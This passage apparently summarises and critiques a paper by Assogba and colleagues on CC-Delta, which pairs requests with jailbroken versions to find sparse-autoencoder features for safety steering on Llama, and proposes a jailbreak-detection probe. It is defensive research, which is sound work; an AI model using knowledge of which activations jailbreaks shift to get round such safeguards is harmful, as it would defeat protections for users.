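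CC-Delta's gains also depend on data curation. Assogba and colleagues paired each request with its own jailbroken version, so the request's topic and wording are the same on both sides and cannot explain the difference in activations. The trade-off on Llama became worse when they compared whole prompts instead of matching the request's tokens, and also when they kept the matching but ranked features only by the size of their change.

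However, matching tokens did not help the dense method. With only the request's tokens, stronger dense steering no longer improved safety. This is the paper's best evidence that the SAE contributed something beyond better data. It is limited to one model, and Assogba and colleagues did not give the dense method an equivalent of the statistical filter.

A developer could adapt the pairs for detection by adding harmless requests in the same wrappers. They could then train a linear probe and a k-sparse SAE probe on the same prompts, holding out the rewritten requests to test both.
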